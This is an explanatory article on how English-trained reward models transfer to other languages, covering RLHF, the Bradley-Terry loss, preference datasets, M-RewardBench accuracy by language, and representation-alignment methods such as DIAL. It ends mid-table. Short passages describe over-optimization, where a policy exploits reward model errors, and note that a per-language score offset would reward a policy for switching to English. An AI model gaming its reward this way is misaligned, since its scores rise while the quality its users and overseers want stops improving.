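# Cross-lingual transfer of English-trained reward models

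## Reward models and the shortage of preferences outside English

A reward model scores a language model's answers to prompts, and the score serves as a proxy for human preference. Developers use it to pick the best of several answers, or to train the language model towards answers that score higher. The reward model is trained on preference data, which records which of two answers a person (or another model) judged better. Most of that data is in English, but many people use language models in other languages, so developers often apply an English-trained reward model to answers in languages such as Turkish or Vietnamese. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. When the answers are in Turkish, English is the source language and Turkish is the target language, and the transfer is zero-shot if the reward model was not trained on any Turkish preference data.

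### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer takes a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and trains it on example prompts with good answers until it responds to questions. The developer then collects preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and trains a reward model on them. In the last step, the developer uses the reward model's scores to further train the fine-tuned language model, now called the policy.

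To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a small linear layer. The new layer converts the network's internal state at the last token of the answer into one number, written r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. The rest of the network comes from the language model, so if all the preference pairs are in English, any ability to process Turkish must come from the language model too.

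Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under it, the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer y_w to the rejected answer y_l depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

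loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the preference probability is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70, so training changes the model most on pairs it orders wrongly. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the loss. The loss therefore trains the model to order answers to the same prompt, but it doesn't set a common zero across prompts, let alone across languages.

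Some datasets contain a "good" or "bad" label for each text, such as a summary, instead of comparisons between pairs. A reward model trained on such data is an ordinary binary classifier, and its output serves as a score in the same way.

### Using the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, which does not change the policy. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The result can be no better than the best of the n answers, and every prompt requires n generations.

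Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that does change the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In RLHF the quantity to maximize is normally the score minus a penalty:

r(x, y) − β [log π(y | x) − log π_SFT(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability of the answer under the current policy, and π_SFT(y | x) is its probability under the fine-tuned model from which training started. Averaged over the policy's answers, the bracketed term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the fine-tuned model's. The coefficient β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for answer quality. If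 a policy is optimized too far against the reward model, it produces answers that exploit the model's errors, and the score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving. This failure is known as over-optimization.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss has the Bradley-Terry form, but the reward model's score is replaced by β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which measures how much more likely the answer is under the policy than under a frozen reference copy. Developers can still use a reward model beforehand to label the preferred answer in each pair.

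DPO also explains part of the vocabulary for reward models. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-REWARDBENCH*, a test of reward models in 23 languages besides English, distinguish three types:

- A classifier reward model is the kind described above, with a layer that outputs one number per answer.
- An implicit reward model is a language model that has gone through DPO and now serves as a scorer. Its score is the log-ratio in the DPO loss.
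- A generative reward model is a language model that receives a prompt and two answers, with instructions on how to judge, and writes a verdict. The practice is also known as LLM-as-a-judge.

The label "English-trained" fits classifier and implicit reward models best, because they are trained on a specific preference dataset whose language is known. A generative judge is often a general-purpose chat model whose developer has not disclosed what preference data it was trained on, or in which languages.

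### Why the preferences are in English

Public preference data was first collected in English, and most of it still is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares nine general-purpose datasets, seven of which contain only English.

| Dataset | Release | Source of the judgments | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | April 2022 | People | English |
| Open Assistant | April 2023 | People | Several |
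| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | GPT-4 | English |
| HelpSteer | November 2023 | People | English |
| Nectar | November 2023 | GPT-4 | English |
| Skywork-Preference | October 2024 | People and models | English |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | October 2024 | People | English |
| INF-ORM-Preference | December 2024 | People and models | English |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | March 2025 | People | English and 13 others |

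Even multilingual preference sets have little data for many of their languages. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 samples, of which 8,063 are in its multilingual part. Chinese makes up 30.2% of that part and Indonesian 2.1%, or about 170 samples. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, are also unevenly distributed. *mR3* (2025) describes a release of 140,000 votes in 126 languages, with 52% of the votes in English, 10% in Polish, 7% in Russian and 5% in Chinese. The other 122 languages share about 36,000 votes, an average of roughly 300 each.

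Preference data outside English is scarce mainly because it is expensive to collect. Raw text for pretraining exists in many languages, if only as translated scripture, but a preference requires a fluent speaker to read two answers and compare them. HelpSteer3-Preference used three to five annotators per sample. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with the data delivered over about six weeks. Preferences are most useful when they compare answers from the current policy or a closely related model, so a serious effort collects them again as the policy improves. Doing the same for twenty languages would multiply most of the cost by twenty. Lambert notes that many new teams avoid collecting human preferences altogether and rely on feedback from AI models or on ready-made reward models.

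Researchers have built multilingual preference datasets, but few are available. *CAPO* (2025) cites four earlier papers that built such datasets and reports that none of the data is public.

Researchers call the amount of data available in a language its resource level, and often describe it with the classes that Pratik Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2020. These run from 0, for languages with almost no digital data, to 5, for languages such as English and Spanish with abundant text and labelled datasets. The classes cover data of all kinds, so a class 5 language can still have very few preference pairs.

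### Options for another language

A developer who wants a reward model for a new language can collect preferences in that language, as *IndoPref* (2025) did for Indonesian. Only this approach records what speakers of the language think of answers written in it. When money is short, developers can sometimes reuse existing human work instead. *CAPO* used machine translations that people had corrected, treating the corrected version as the chosen answer and the raw output as the rejected one, with 100 samples for each of eight translation directions out of English. These pairs reflect human judgments of wording and accuracy, but they cover only translation and omit most of what a chat model has to do.

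Another route is to machine-translate English preference pairs and train a reward model on the result, which researchers call translate-train. This requires no annotators, but each target language needs its own translated dataset and reward model, and translation errors enter both the chosen and the rejected answers. Okapi, a 2023 dataset in 26 languages, also used translation into English. According to Gureja and colleagues, its developers translated prompts out of English, had a model answer them, then translated the answers back into English for ChatGPT to rank.

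Reusing an English-trained reward model unchanged requires no preference data in the target language, so one model can serve every language. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on summarization and open-ended dialogue. Researchers still use a single reward model across languages. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning in seven languages, uses one with 8 billion parameters.

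In zero-shot transfer, a multilingual model fine-tuned on labelled examples in one language performs the same task in others. Work from 2019 and 2020 had shown that this often succeeds. When Wu and colleagues applied it to reward models, which are a kind of classifier, they expected the same result.

The expectation that an English-trained reward model will transfer to other languages rests on its base model. "English-trained" means only that the preference data is wholly or mostly English, whatever languages the base model saw in pretraining. Wu and colleagues built their reward models on multilingual base models, mT5-XL for summarization and PaLM-2-XXS for dialogue. Such a base model has already processed large amounts of text in the target language, so only the preferences come from another language. Other reward models use a base model pretrained mainly on English, which may represent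 Turkish text poorly. If one of these gives a good Turkish answer a low score, the cause can be the model's poor representation of Turkish, preferences learned from English data, or both. Results for one kind of model are weak evidence about the other, so a report of successful or failed transfer is hard to interpret unless it names the base model.

### Accuracy, agreement and win rate

Accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher, and guessing yields 50%. RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs on chat, safety and reasoning, has been the usual test for English. Gureja and colleagues translated it into 23 other languages with Google Translate and filtered out faulty or untranslatable items. Because the resulting pairs are parallel, researchers can compare a model's accuracy in English with its accuracy in the other languages.

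Parallel pairs keep the flaws of the original. Wang and colleagues point out that in RewardBench's mathematics items, the chosen solutions put the final answer in a box, while the rejected ones put it after a heading. A reward model can get these pairs right from the layout alone. Translation probably preserves the layout, and if so, accuracy on mathematics overstates how much of the model's ability to judge solutions has transferred.

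Two equal accuracies can also conceal very different behaviour, and this is the reason for measuring label agreement. Gureja and colleagues compare the answer that a reward model favours in English with the one it favours for the same item in another language, and summarize the match with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate to expect by chance. A κ of 1 means identical choices throughout, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Take a model that is right on 75 of 100 pairs in English and on 75 in Indonesian. If the 25 errors fall on the same pairs in both languages, κ is 1. If they fall on different pairs, the model's choices differ on 50 of the 100, and with chance agreement at 50% κ is 0, although the accuracies are the same. Agreement alone proves nothing about quality either, since a model can repeat its English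 mistakes faithfully in every language. The two measures do come apart in practice: Gemma 2 9B has a higher average accuracy than Llama 3 70B on M-RewardBench, yet Llama 3 70B is the more consistent across languages.

Kappa is also commonly used in this literature to measure how far human annotators agree with one another on the same sample. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.857 of this kind for the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference. That figure reflects the quality of the data and doesn't measure any reward model's consistency.

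Win rate measures the optimized policy, as the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its answer to a stated opponent's. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the opponent is the SFT model in the target language, so 50% means that the reward model brought no gain. The result depends on the judge. They used two large language models and, for some language pairs, people with native or advanced command of the language. On summaries, one of the model judges, PaLM-2-L, agreed with people 65% of the time in English and 66% in Spanish, about as often as people agreed with each other (63% and 67%). The human evaluations used 250 comparisons per language pair for reinforcement learning and 100 for best-of-n. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so a win rate of 58% would not be clearly different from no gain.

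A reward model with high accuracy may not produce a policy with a high win rate. Accuracy is tested on fixed pairs of answers, usually written by other models, while optimization favors whichever of the policy's own answers score highest, including answers unlike any in the test. Ivison and colleagues found in 2024 that, in English, a reward model with a better RewardBench score does not necessarily produce a better policy after PPO. Gureja and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on their multilingual version of RewardBench predicts a policy's quality in other languages.

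## How a score learned in English can apply to another language

In a classifier reward model, the linear layer computes the score from the network's internal state, the hidden vector h. It multiplies each of the vector's numbers (typically a few thousand) by a learned weight and adds up the results:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

The linear layer receives only h, not the words. If an English answer and its Turkish translation produced the same h, they would get the same score, and everything the model had learned from English preferences would apply to Turkish. In practice the vectors differ between languages, so transfer depends on how they differ.

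### The language part cancels within one language

A simplified illustration treats the hidden vector as a sum of three parts:

h = c + ℓ + e

Here c is the content part, which is the same for an answer and its translation. The language part ℓ is the same for every answer in a given language. The error part e is whatever the network gets wrong about this particular answer. A real network doesn't separate these parts so cleanly, and the language of a text can change how the network represents its content. Still, the sum makes it easy to see why some comparisons transfer better than others. For two answers in Turkish, the difference in score is

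r₁ − r₂ = w · (c₁ − c₂) + w · (e₁ − e₂)

The language part has cancelled, because both answers contain the same ℓ. Suppose that Turkish text lowers every score by 3 points and that there is no error:

| Answer | From content | From language | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer, English | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Weaker answer, English | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Better answer, Turkish | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Weaker answer, Turkish | 1 | −3 | −2 |

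The model ranks the answers correctly within each language, with a gap of 1 point in both. But its scores are not calibrated across languages, because the weaker English answer scores 2 points more than the better Turkish one. The training loss doesn't prevent this because it sets no common zero point across languages. Developers can avoid the problem by comparing answers only within a language, as *CroCo* does.

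Tests of real reward models suggest that the part of a score that depends on language can be large. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, took 100 items per language from a cultural-knowledge question set, kept each prompt in its original language, and scored the answer in ten languages. Equivalent answers often received different scores, by an amount that depended on the reward model and the prompt language. On Chinese prompts, the classifier that did best on their benchmark was fairly consistent, while two others scored English answers higher. They also tested Arabic, Chinese and Spanish items by changing either the central cultural fact in an answer or only a surface feature, such as its language or phrasing. The four weaker classifiers' scores changed more when a surface feature changed than when the fact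 did.

Part of this difference may be legitimate. Someone who asks a question in Spanish has good reason to mark down an answer in Thai, and a reward model that does the same is not miscalibrated. But that can't explain a preference for English answers to prompts in other languages.

One remedy is to measure the offsets and correct for them. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) does this for a different reward, the similarity between an answer and a reference text, which also varies between language pairs when the content is equivalent. The method uses 30 translated references and mismatched answers to estimate the usual range of similarities for each language pair, then uses this range to adjust the raw scores during training.

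In reinforcement learning, a constant offset is harmless as long as the policy always answers in the language of the prompt, because adding the same amount to every answer doesn't change which policy is best. But if the policy can switch languages, the offset rewards switching. In the example above, a policy that answered Turkish prompts in English would gain 3 points without any improvement in content. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) reports a comparable imbalance in training on Indic languages. When the answers to one prompt were in different scripts, those in Latin script received 0.168 more reward on average. These rewards came from task graders rather than a preference model, and many of the graders accept English field names and other machine-readable output. The same arithmetic still applies, because the answers to such a prompt don't share a language offset that would cancel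 out.

### Error makes the ranking less accurate

Cancellation removes the language part from a comparison but leaves the error part. Suppose that the true gap between two answers is 1 point, and that the model adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s to each score. The error in the difference then has standard deviation s√2, and the model ranks the pair correctly with probability

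accuracy = Φ(1 / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If s is 0.5, the accuracy is about 92%. If s is 1.5, it falls to about 68%. These could be the same reward model with the same weights, used in English and in a language that its base model represents less well. The preferences have transferred perfectly in both cases, and only the reading of the answers has become noisier.

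If the errors in the two languages are independent, these two accuracies imply that the model makes the same choice in both on only about 65% of such pairs, a Cohen's κ of roughly 0.3. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model that misjudges an argument in English may misjudge its translation in the same way. But some of the error must be specific to the language, since none of the 25 reward models Gureja and colleagues tested agreed completely with its own English choices. *Relic* (2025) reports that reward models trained on high-resource languages are often unreliable in low-resource Indic languages, as one would expect if the error grows when the base model has seen less text in that language.

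The illustration also suggests that errors in processing a Turkish prompt can reverse the order of the two answers only if they shift the answers' scores by different amounts. An error that shifts both scores equally cancels, just as the language part does.

### How English training changes a Turkish score

The sum of three parts describes a finished reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive how the scores change during training. They assume that the network producing the hidden vectors is frozen, so that training changes only w. After one step on a preference pair with hidden vectors h⁺ (chosen) and h⁻ (rejected), the score of any other answer, with hidden vector h̄, changes by

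Δr = η g · ⟨h̄, h⁺ − h⁻⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, η is the learning rate, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The formula does not include the words of the two answers, so an English pair can change the score of a Turkish answer that shares no tokens with it.

Subtracting the formula for one Turkish answer from the formula for another gives the change in the gap between them:

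Δ(r₁ − r₂) = η g · ⟨h̄₁ − h̄₂, h⁺ − h⁻⟩

Training on an English pair in which a correct answer beats an incorrect one will therefore help the model rank two Turkish answers if the step from incorrect to correct points in a similar direction in both languages. This can be true even when the English and Turkish vectors are far apart.

This also explains how a reward model can miss a quality that its base model represents well. Turkish, unlike English, has an informal and a formal word for "you", *sen* and *siz*, and choosing the wrong one can make an answer rude. Suppose that the hidden vector records the choice of pronoun along a direction q in which English answers never differ. Training on English pairs then doesn't change the weight on q. If that weight is zero, w · q = 0, and two Turkish answers that differ only in the pronoun receive the same score apart from error. The model's accuracy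 on such pairs is 50%, however small the error is. In practice the weight would keep its small random starting value, which could favour either pronoun. A better base model reduces the error but doesn't add a preference that was absent from the training data.

Developers usually train the whole network, not just the last layer. Razin and colleagues did the same, and their results still matched the theory. They trained classifier and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. The classifiers generalized better than the implicit models, whose scores depend on the probabilities of particular tokens. In a small controlled test with English paraphrases, the classifiers ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked about 2%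 correctly. Even the classifiers lost some accuracy on the altered UltraFeedback answers, so their hidden vectors do not preserve all the relevant information when the wording or language changes. Implicit models do not always fail in another language, though. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) reports that one trained on English gave useful scores in Spanish, Russian, German and French.

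### What fine-tuning does to the hidden vectors

If transfer depends on the base model's hidden vectors, fine-tuning that distorts those vectors could damage transfer. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* that English preference data does the least damage. They machine-translated about 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, then trained separate reward models on the English data and each translation, starting from two multilingual base models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

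To compare the results, they ran the same passage through each reward model in all five languages and stacked the five final hidden vectors into a matrix. They then computed the share of the largest singular value:

f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

The singular values measure how far the five vectors spread over separate directions. If all five point the same way, only σ₁ is above zero and f is 1. If they are equally long and at right angles to one another, f is 0.2. Hong and colleagues found that f stayed closest to the base model's value in the English-trained reward models. It moved furthest from that value, towards 1, in the Korean-trained ones, and the changes were larger in Llama than in Qwen. Hong and colleagues interpret a rise in f as a collapse of the base model's representations. This fits their accuracy results, in which the English-trained model beat the target-language one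 on average in all four languages, by a wider margin with Llama than with Qwen in three of them.

The link between f and transfer is less direct than this suggests. A value near 1 means that a passage and its translations have nearly the same direction in the hidden space. This is good for transfer if the language part has disappeared and the content part is intact, but bad if the vectors of different passages, or of good and bad answers, have also merged. Because f compares a passage only with its own translations, it can't distinguish these cases. A more informative test would measure whether chosen and rejected answers remain separable in each language.

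The Korean pairs were machine translations and the English ones were not, so the greater distortion could come from translation errors as well as the language itself. The comparison is also small, with ten reward models built from two base models and five training languages. The paper's appendix adds a larger base model, Qwen2.5-7B, for which the Spanish-trained reward model is slightly more accurate in Spanish than the English-trained one. The published singular-value comparison covers only the two 3B models, so it doesn't show whether the representations changed along with the accuracies.

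Hong and colleagues also compared the base models' token embeddings across languages before any reward training. An embedding is the vector that represents a token, and they measured its length (norm). In OLMo-1B and SmolLM-1.7B, which were trained mainly on English text, the distribution of norms for English tokens was visibly different from those for the other four languages, especially Korean and Chinese. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, the distributions were similar. Hong and colleagues infer that the multilingual models were trained on enough text in each language to represent it in detail. Only 8% of Llama 3's pretraining data was multilingual, but that is still about 1.2 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens.

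Similar norms are plausible evidence of adequate training but not much evidence of similar meaning, because a norm measures a vector's length and not its direction. The tokens for "correct" in English and Korean could have equal norms and point in unrelated directions. Hong and colleagues trained their own reward models only on Llama and Qwen, so the comparison doesn't test whether a reward model built on OLMo or SmolLM would transfer worse. It is still reasonable to expect worse transfer, and the embedding analysis is one weak reason to expect it.

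### Training the languages to look alike

Hong and colleagues measured representations without changing them. A stronger test is to change them and see whether transfer improves. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) does this with a method called DIAL, which needs labelled preference pairs in English and unlabelled text in the target language.

DIAL adds a second output, the critic, next to the usual reward layer. Training alternates between two steps:

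- The critic learns to give English hidden vectors higher values than target-language ones. With a limit on how steeply its output can change, the difference in average value estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of vectors into the other.
- The language model then changes its hidden vectors to reduce that distance, while the reward layer learns from the English preference pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

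Wu and Choudhury used Gemma-2b as the base model. Their data came from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains questions from Reddit and pairs of answers. They chose three forums, on legal advice, science questions and simple explanations, with 13,000 to 20,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples each, and machine-translated the data into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Averaged over the three forums, the accuracies were:

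| What the model learned from | Korean | Thai | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences (base model prompted to choose) | 57% | 56% | 55% | 56% |
| English preferences | 61% | 63% | 63% | 62% |
| English preferences, plus next-token prediction on target text | 62% | 61% | 62% | 62% |
| English preferences, plus DIAL on target text | 66% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Target-language preferences | 66% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
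| English and target-language preferences | 67% | 69% | 68% | 68% |

Training on English preferences alone put the model's accuracy 12 points above chance, about three-quarters of the 16 points that target-language preferences gave. DIAL closed the remaining gap. It improved on English-only training in eight of the nine combinations of forum and language. The exception was simple explanations in Chinese, where the English-only model already matched the one trained on Chinese preferences. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the individual gains are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such consistent gains.

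The control model in the third row of the table also trained on text in the target language, but by predicting the next token. It gained nothing on average, so exposure to more Korean text doesn't explain DIAL's improvement.

The simplified illustration doesn't fully explain the improvement. Both answers in every test pair are in the same language, so the language part cancels, and removing it should leave the accuracy unchanged. DIAL must have changed something else as well. Wu and Choudhury's plots of the hidden vectors suggest that it also aligned the differences between good and bad answers across languages. With English-only training on the legal forum, chosen and rejected answers moved apart in English but stayed mixed in Korean. With DIAL, they moved apart in both languages, and the chosen Korean answers ended up near the chosen English ones. The plots compress a high-dimensional space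 into two dimensions, which can distort distances, so the accuracies are better evidence.

Wu and Choudhury also prove a bound that gives the method a rationale:

target error ≤ English error + (K / 2) × distance

The distance is the Wasserstein distance between the English and target data, and K limits how quickly the score can change with its input. The bound assumes a single true reward function for both languages, so it doesn't cover a quality that matters only in the target language. The experiment couldn't detect such a quality either, because the Korean preferences were the original English judgments attached to translated answers. Translation also made the test easier for DIAL than most real uses would be, since the English and target texts came from the same forums and covered the same topics.

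Matching two sets of vectors overall doesn't guarantee that the right points line up. The critic never learns which Korean answer corresponds to which English one, so in principle the method could reduce the distance while placing good Korean answers near bad English ones. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge this kind of shortcut as a limitation and suggest using more diverse target data to address it.

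### When aligned representations do and don't help

Two papers from 2026 examine that problem more closely. Both train a classifier on one language and test it on others, which is close to using an English-trained reward model on another language, although neither paper studies reward models.

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained small transformers on arithmetic in two artificial languages. The languages described the same 113 numbers but shared no tokens, and sums wrapped around at 113 as hours do on a clock. When the models learned only addition, they stored the answers for both languages in almost the same subspace of the hidden space, with an overlap of 0.94 out of 1. But the two languages' vectors for the same number were unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02.

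This is because addition alone doesn't identify the numbers. Doubling every number in a correct sum gives another correct sum, so a model can be right in both languages without matching "three" in one with "three" in the other. Adding a second task, picking the larger of two numbers, prevents this because it fixes their order. The average cosine similarity then rose to 0.84.

Riemenschneider and Frank then trained a linear classifier in one language to recognize whether a result was a particular number, and tested it in the other language. Its accuracy was 49%, no better than chance, when the network had been trained only on addition, and about 77% when the network had been trained on both tasks. When the network had been trained on addition and subtraction, which together identify only zero, accuracy was 81% when the number was zero and 52% when it was one. The pattern was the same when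 they froze the network and trained only the classifier, so the difference was already present in the hidden vectors.

A shared space isn't enough for a reward model to transfer. English and Turkish could represent the quality of an answer with the same directions but give those directions different meanings, and w would then score the wrong thing in Turkish. Natural languages have many more clues to which things correspond, including names, loanwords and translated documents, so a failure as complete as the one in the addition-only models is unlikely. But Riemenschneider and Frank expect alignment to be less reliable for rarely mentioned things and for languages with less data. If so, a reward model could transfer well on common topics and badly on obscure ones within the same language.

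In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) first trained XLM-R, an existing model with 270 million parameters, to represent translations more similarly, using four language pairs and seven combinations of training losses. They then trained it in English either to classify sentences by topic or to tag words by part of speech, and tested it in nine other languages.

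For sentence classification, the benefit depended on how much of the network they trained afterwards. When they froze the network and trained only the final layer, every combination that included a sentence-level alignment loss raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points from a baseline of 72%. When they trained the whole network, the same combinations changed accuracy by at most a point from a baseline of 88%. Aligning individual tokens alone lowered accuracy in both settings, by as much as 20 points with a frozen network. Across the experiments, the usual measures of closeness between languages didn't reliably predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

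Veitsman and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the training updates. The updates that aligned the languages were often compatible with those for sentence classification, but unrelated or opposed to those for tagging words. A reward model gives one score to a whole answer, which is closer to classifying sentences than to tagging words, so sentence-level alignment is the more promising kind. But developers usually train the whole network of a reward model, and alignment brought almost no gain in that setting. DIAL instead aligns the languages while the model learns the preferences, so later training can't undo the alignment. This may be why its gains survived, although neither experiment tests this directly.

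## How accuracy changes with the language and its resources

If a reward model's ability to process the target language comes from its base model, its accuracy should fall most in the languages where the base model is weakest. M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench released in October 2024, can be used to test this because it has about 2,870 parallel preference pairs in each language.

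### Losses from English on M-RewardBench

All 25 reward models that Gureja and colleagues tested were less accurate outside English. Accuracy fell by 3% on average for generative reward models and by more than 8% for classifier and implicit ones. The largest drops were 6% among generative models and more than 13% among both classifier and implicit models. The models ranked much the same across languages, with a correlation of 0.92 between accuracy in English and average accuracy in the other languages.

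Size probably explains part of the difference between generative models and classifiers. The generative models include GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and several with 32 billion parameters or more, while the classifiers have about 7 to 13 billion. A small drop in accuracy from English to other languages also doesn't imply high accuracy in those languages. URM Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier, averages 76.2% outside English, while Llama 3.1 8B averages 63.8% as a judge. The classifier is more accurate in every language except Hebrew, where the two are equal.

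A single reward model's accuracy can vary widely between languages. GPT-4 Turbo stays between 81.9% and 85.2%, but URM Llama 3.1 8B ranges from 79.8% in Spanish to 64.0% in Hebrew. Tülu 2.5 13B RM, another classifier, gets only 56.3% in Hindi, not far above chance.

| Reward model | Spanish | Chinese | Turkish | Hindi | Greek | Persian | Hebrew | Average, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
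| GPT-4 Turbo (generative) | 84.7 | 83.1 | 82.9 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 83.5 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B (classifier) | 79.8 | 79.0 | 75.5 | 72.9 | 73.3 | 74.2 | 64.0 | 76.2 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B (classifier) | 75.4 | 72.0 | 69.9 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 64.4 | 70.3 | 70.5 |
| Eurus RM 7B (classifier) | 74.0 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 67.3 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM (classifier) | 74.8 | 65.7 | 61.6 | 56.3 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 57.2 | 66.9 |

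The losses also depend on the kind of question. M-RewardBench has four main categories: ordinary chat, hard chat (where the worse answer is difficult to spot), safety, and reasoning (mathematics and programming). The next table gives the change from English in percentage points, averaged over the ten models that did best on the benchmark.

| Category | Pairs per language | Average of ten models | GPT-4 Turbo | URM Llama 3.1 8B | BTRM Qwen 2 7B |
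|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 296 | −6.2 | −1.6 | −20.8 | −10.3 |
| Hard chat | 407 | −5.6 | −3.6 | −8.0 | −4.0 |
| Safety | 736 | −6.0 | −3.2 | −3.4 | −11.7 |
| Reasoning | 1,430 | −2.3 | +0.8 | −6.6 | −4.7 |

URM, BTRM and the implicit reward model Tülu 2 13B DPO account for most of the average loss in ordinary chat. They lost between 10 and 21 points, while none of the seven generative models lost more than 3. In hard chat, the generative models did no better than the other three. Accuracy fell least in reasoning, perhaps because the answers contain formulas and code that change little between languages. Since reasoning makes up half of the pairs, the benchmark may understate the loss for a developer whose users mostly want conversation.

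Agreement with a model's own English choices follows a similar pattern. Gureja and colleagues found that most of the disagreements among generative models were in chat, with fewer in reasoning and safety, where answers are usually verifiable. They also found weak or even negative agreement (κ) on many individual Indonesian items.

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports similar inconsistency among five prompted judges across five tasks and 25 languages. Their average Fleiss' kappa, a version of κ for more than two sets of labels, was about 0.3, and consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages.

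### Separating the causes of the gaps

Gureja and colleagues found that accuracy tends to rise with a language's resource class. Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan languages averaged about 67.5%, and Afro-Asiatic and Turkic languages about 62.5%. Languages written in Latin or Cyrillic script did better than those in other scripts. Some of these groups are very small, though. Turkish is the only Turkic language in the benchmark, Chinese the only Sino-Tibetan one, and Arabic and Hebrew the only Afro-Asiatic ones.

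Accuracy in individual languages only loosely follows their resource class. The averages below are over the 23 models in the paper's full results and use the classes that Gureja and colleagues list.

| Language | Resource class | Script | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 4 | Latin | 70.5% |
| Spanish | 5 | Latin | 70.4% |
| Romanian | 3 | Latin | 68.6% |
| Indonesian | 3 | Latin | 68.6% |
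| Ukrainian | 3 | Cyrillic | 68.4% |
| Japanese | 5 | Japanese | 67.4% |
| Turkish | 4 | Latin | 65.6% |
| Greek | 3 | Greek | 65.0% |
| Hindi | 4 | Devanagari | 64.7% |
| Hebrew | 3 | Hebrew | 64.4% |
| Persian | 4 | Arabic | 64.1% |

Portuguese and Persian are in the same class, yet they are at opposite ends of the table. Romanian and Indonesian are two classes below Japanese and still score higher. Family doesn't explain the order either, since Persian, Hindi and Greek are Indo-European, like Portuguese. (The paper's text names Arabic as the lowest language, but Persian scores below Arabic for 21 of the 23 models.)

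A reward model's accuracy in a language probably depends partly on how well its base model learned that language. URM, which is built on Llama 3.1, scores 73.3% in Greek and 64.0% in Hebrew, while BTRM, which is built on Qwen 2, scores 60.5% in Greek and 70.3% in Hebrew. Both models were tested on the same translations, so neither poor Hebrew translations nor a general shortage of Hebrew text can explain why only URM does worse in Hebrew. The two models also differ in their preference training, but the simplest explanation is that their base models learned Greek and Hebrew to different degrees. A language's resource class doesn't show how much of the available text a base model's developer used.

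Preference training can matter even when the base model is the same. Hong and colleagues tested four off-the-shelf reward models on their own translation of RewardBench. The two classifiers, ArmoRM-8B and OffsetBias-8B, are both built on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Self-Taught-Llama-70B and GPT-4o are generative.

| Reward model | English | Spanish | Italian | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
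| ArmoRM-8B | 90.4 | 80.1 | 78.9 | 71.5 | 69.6 |
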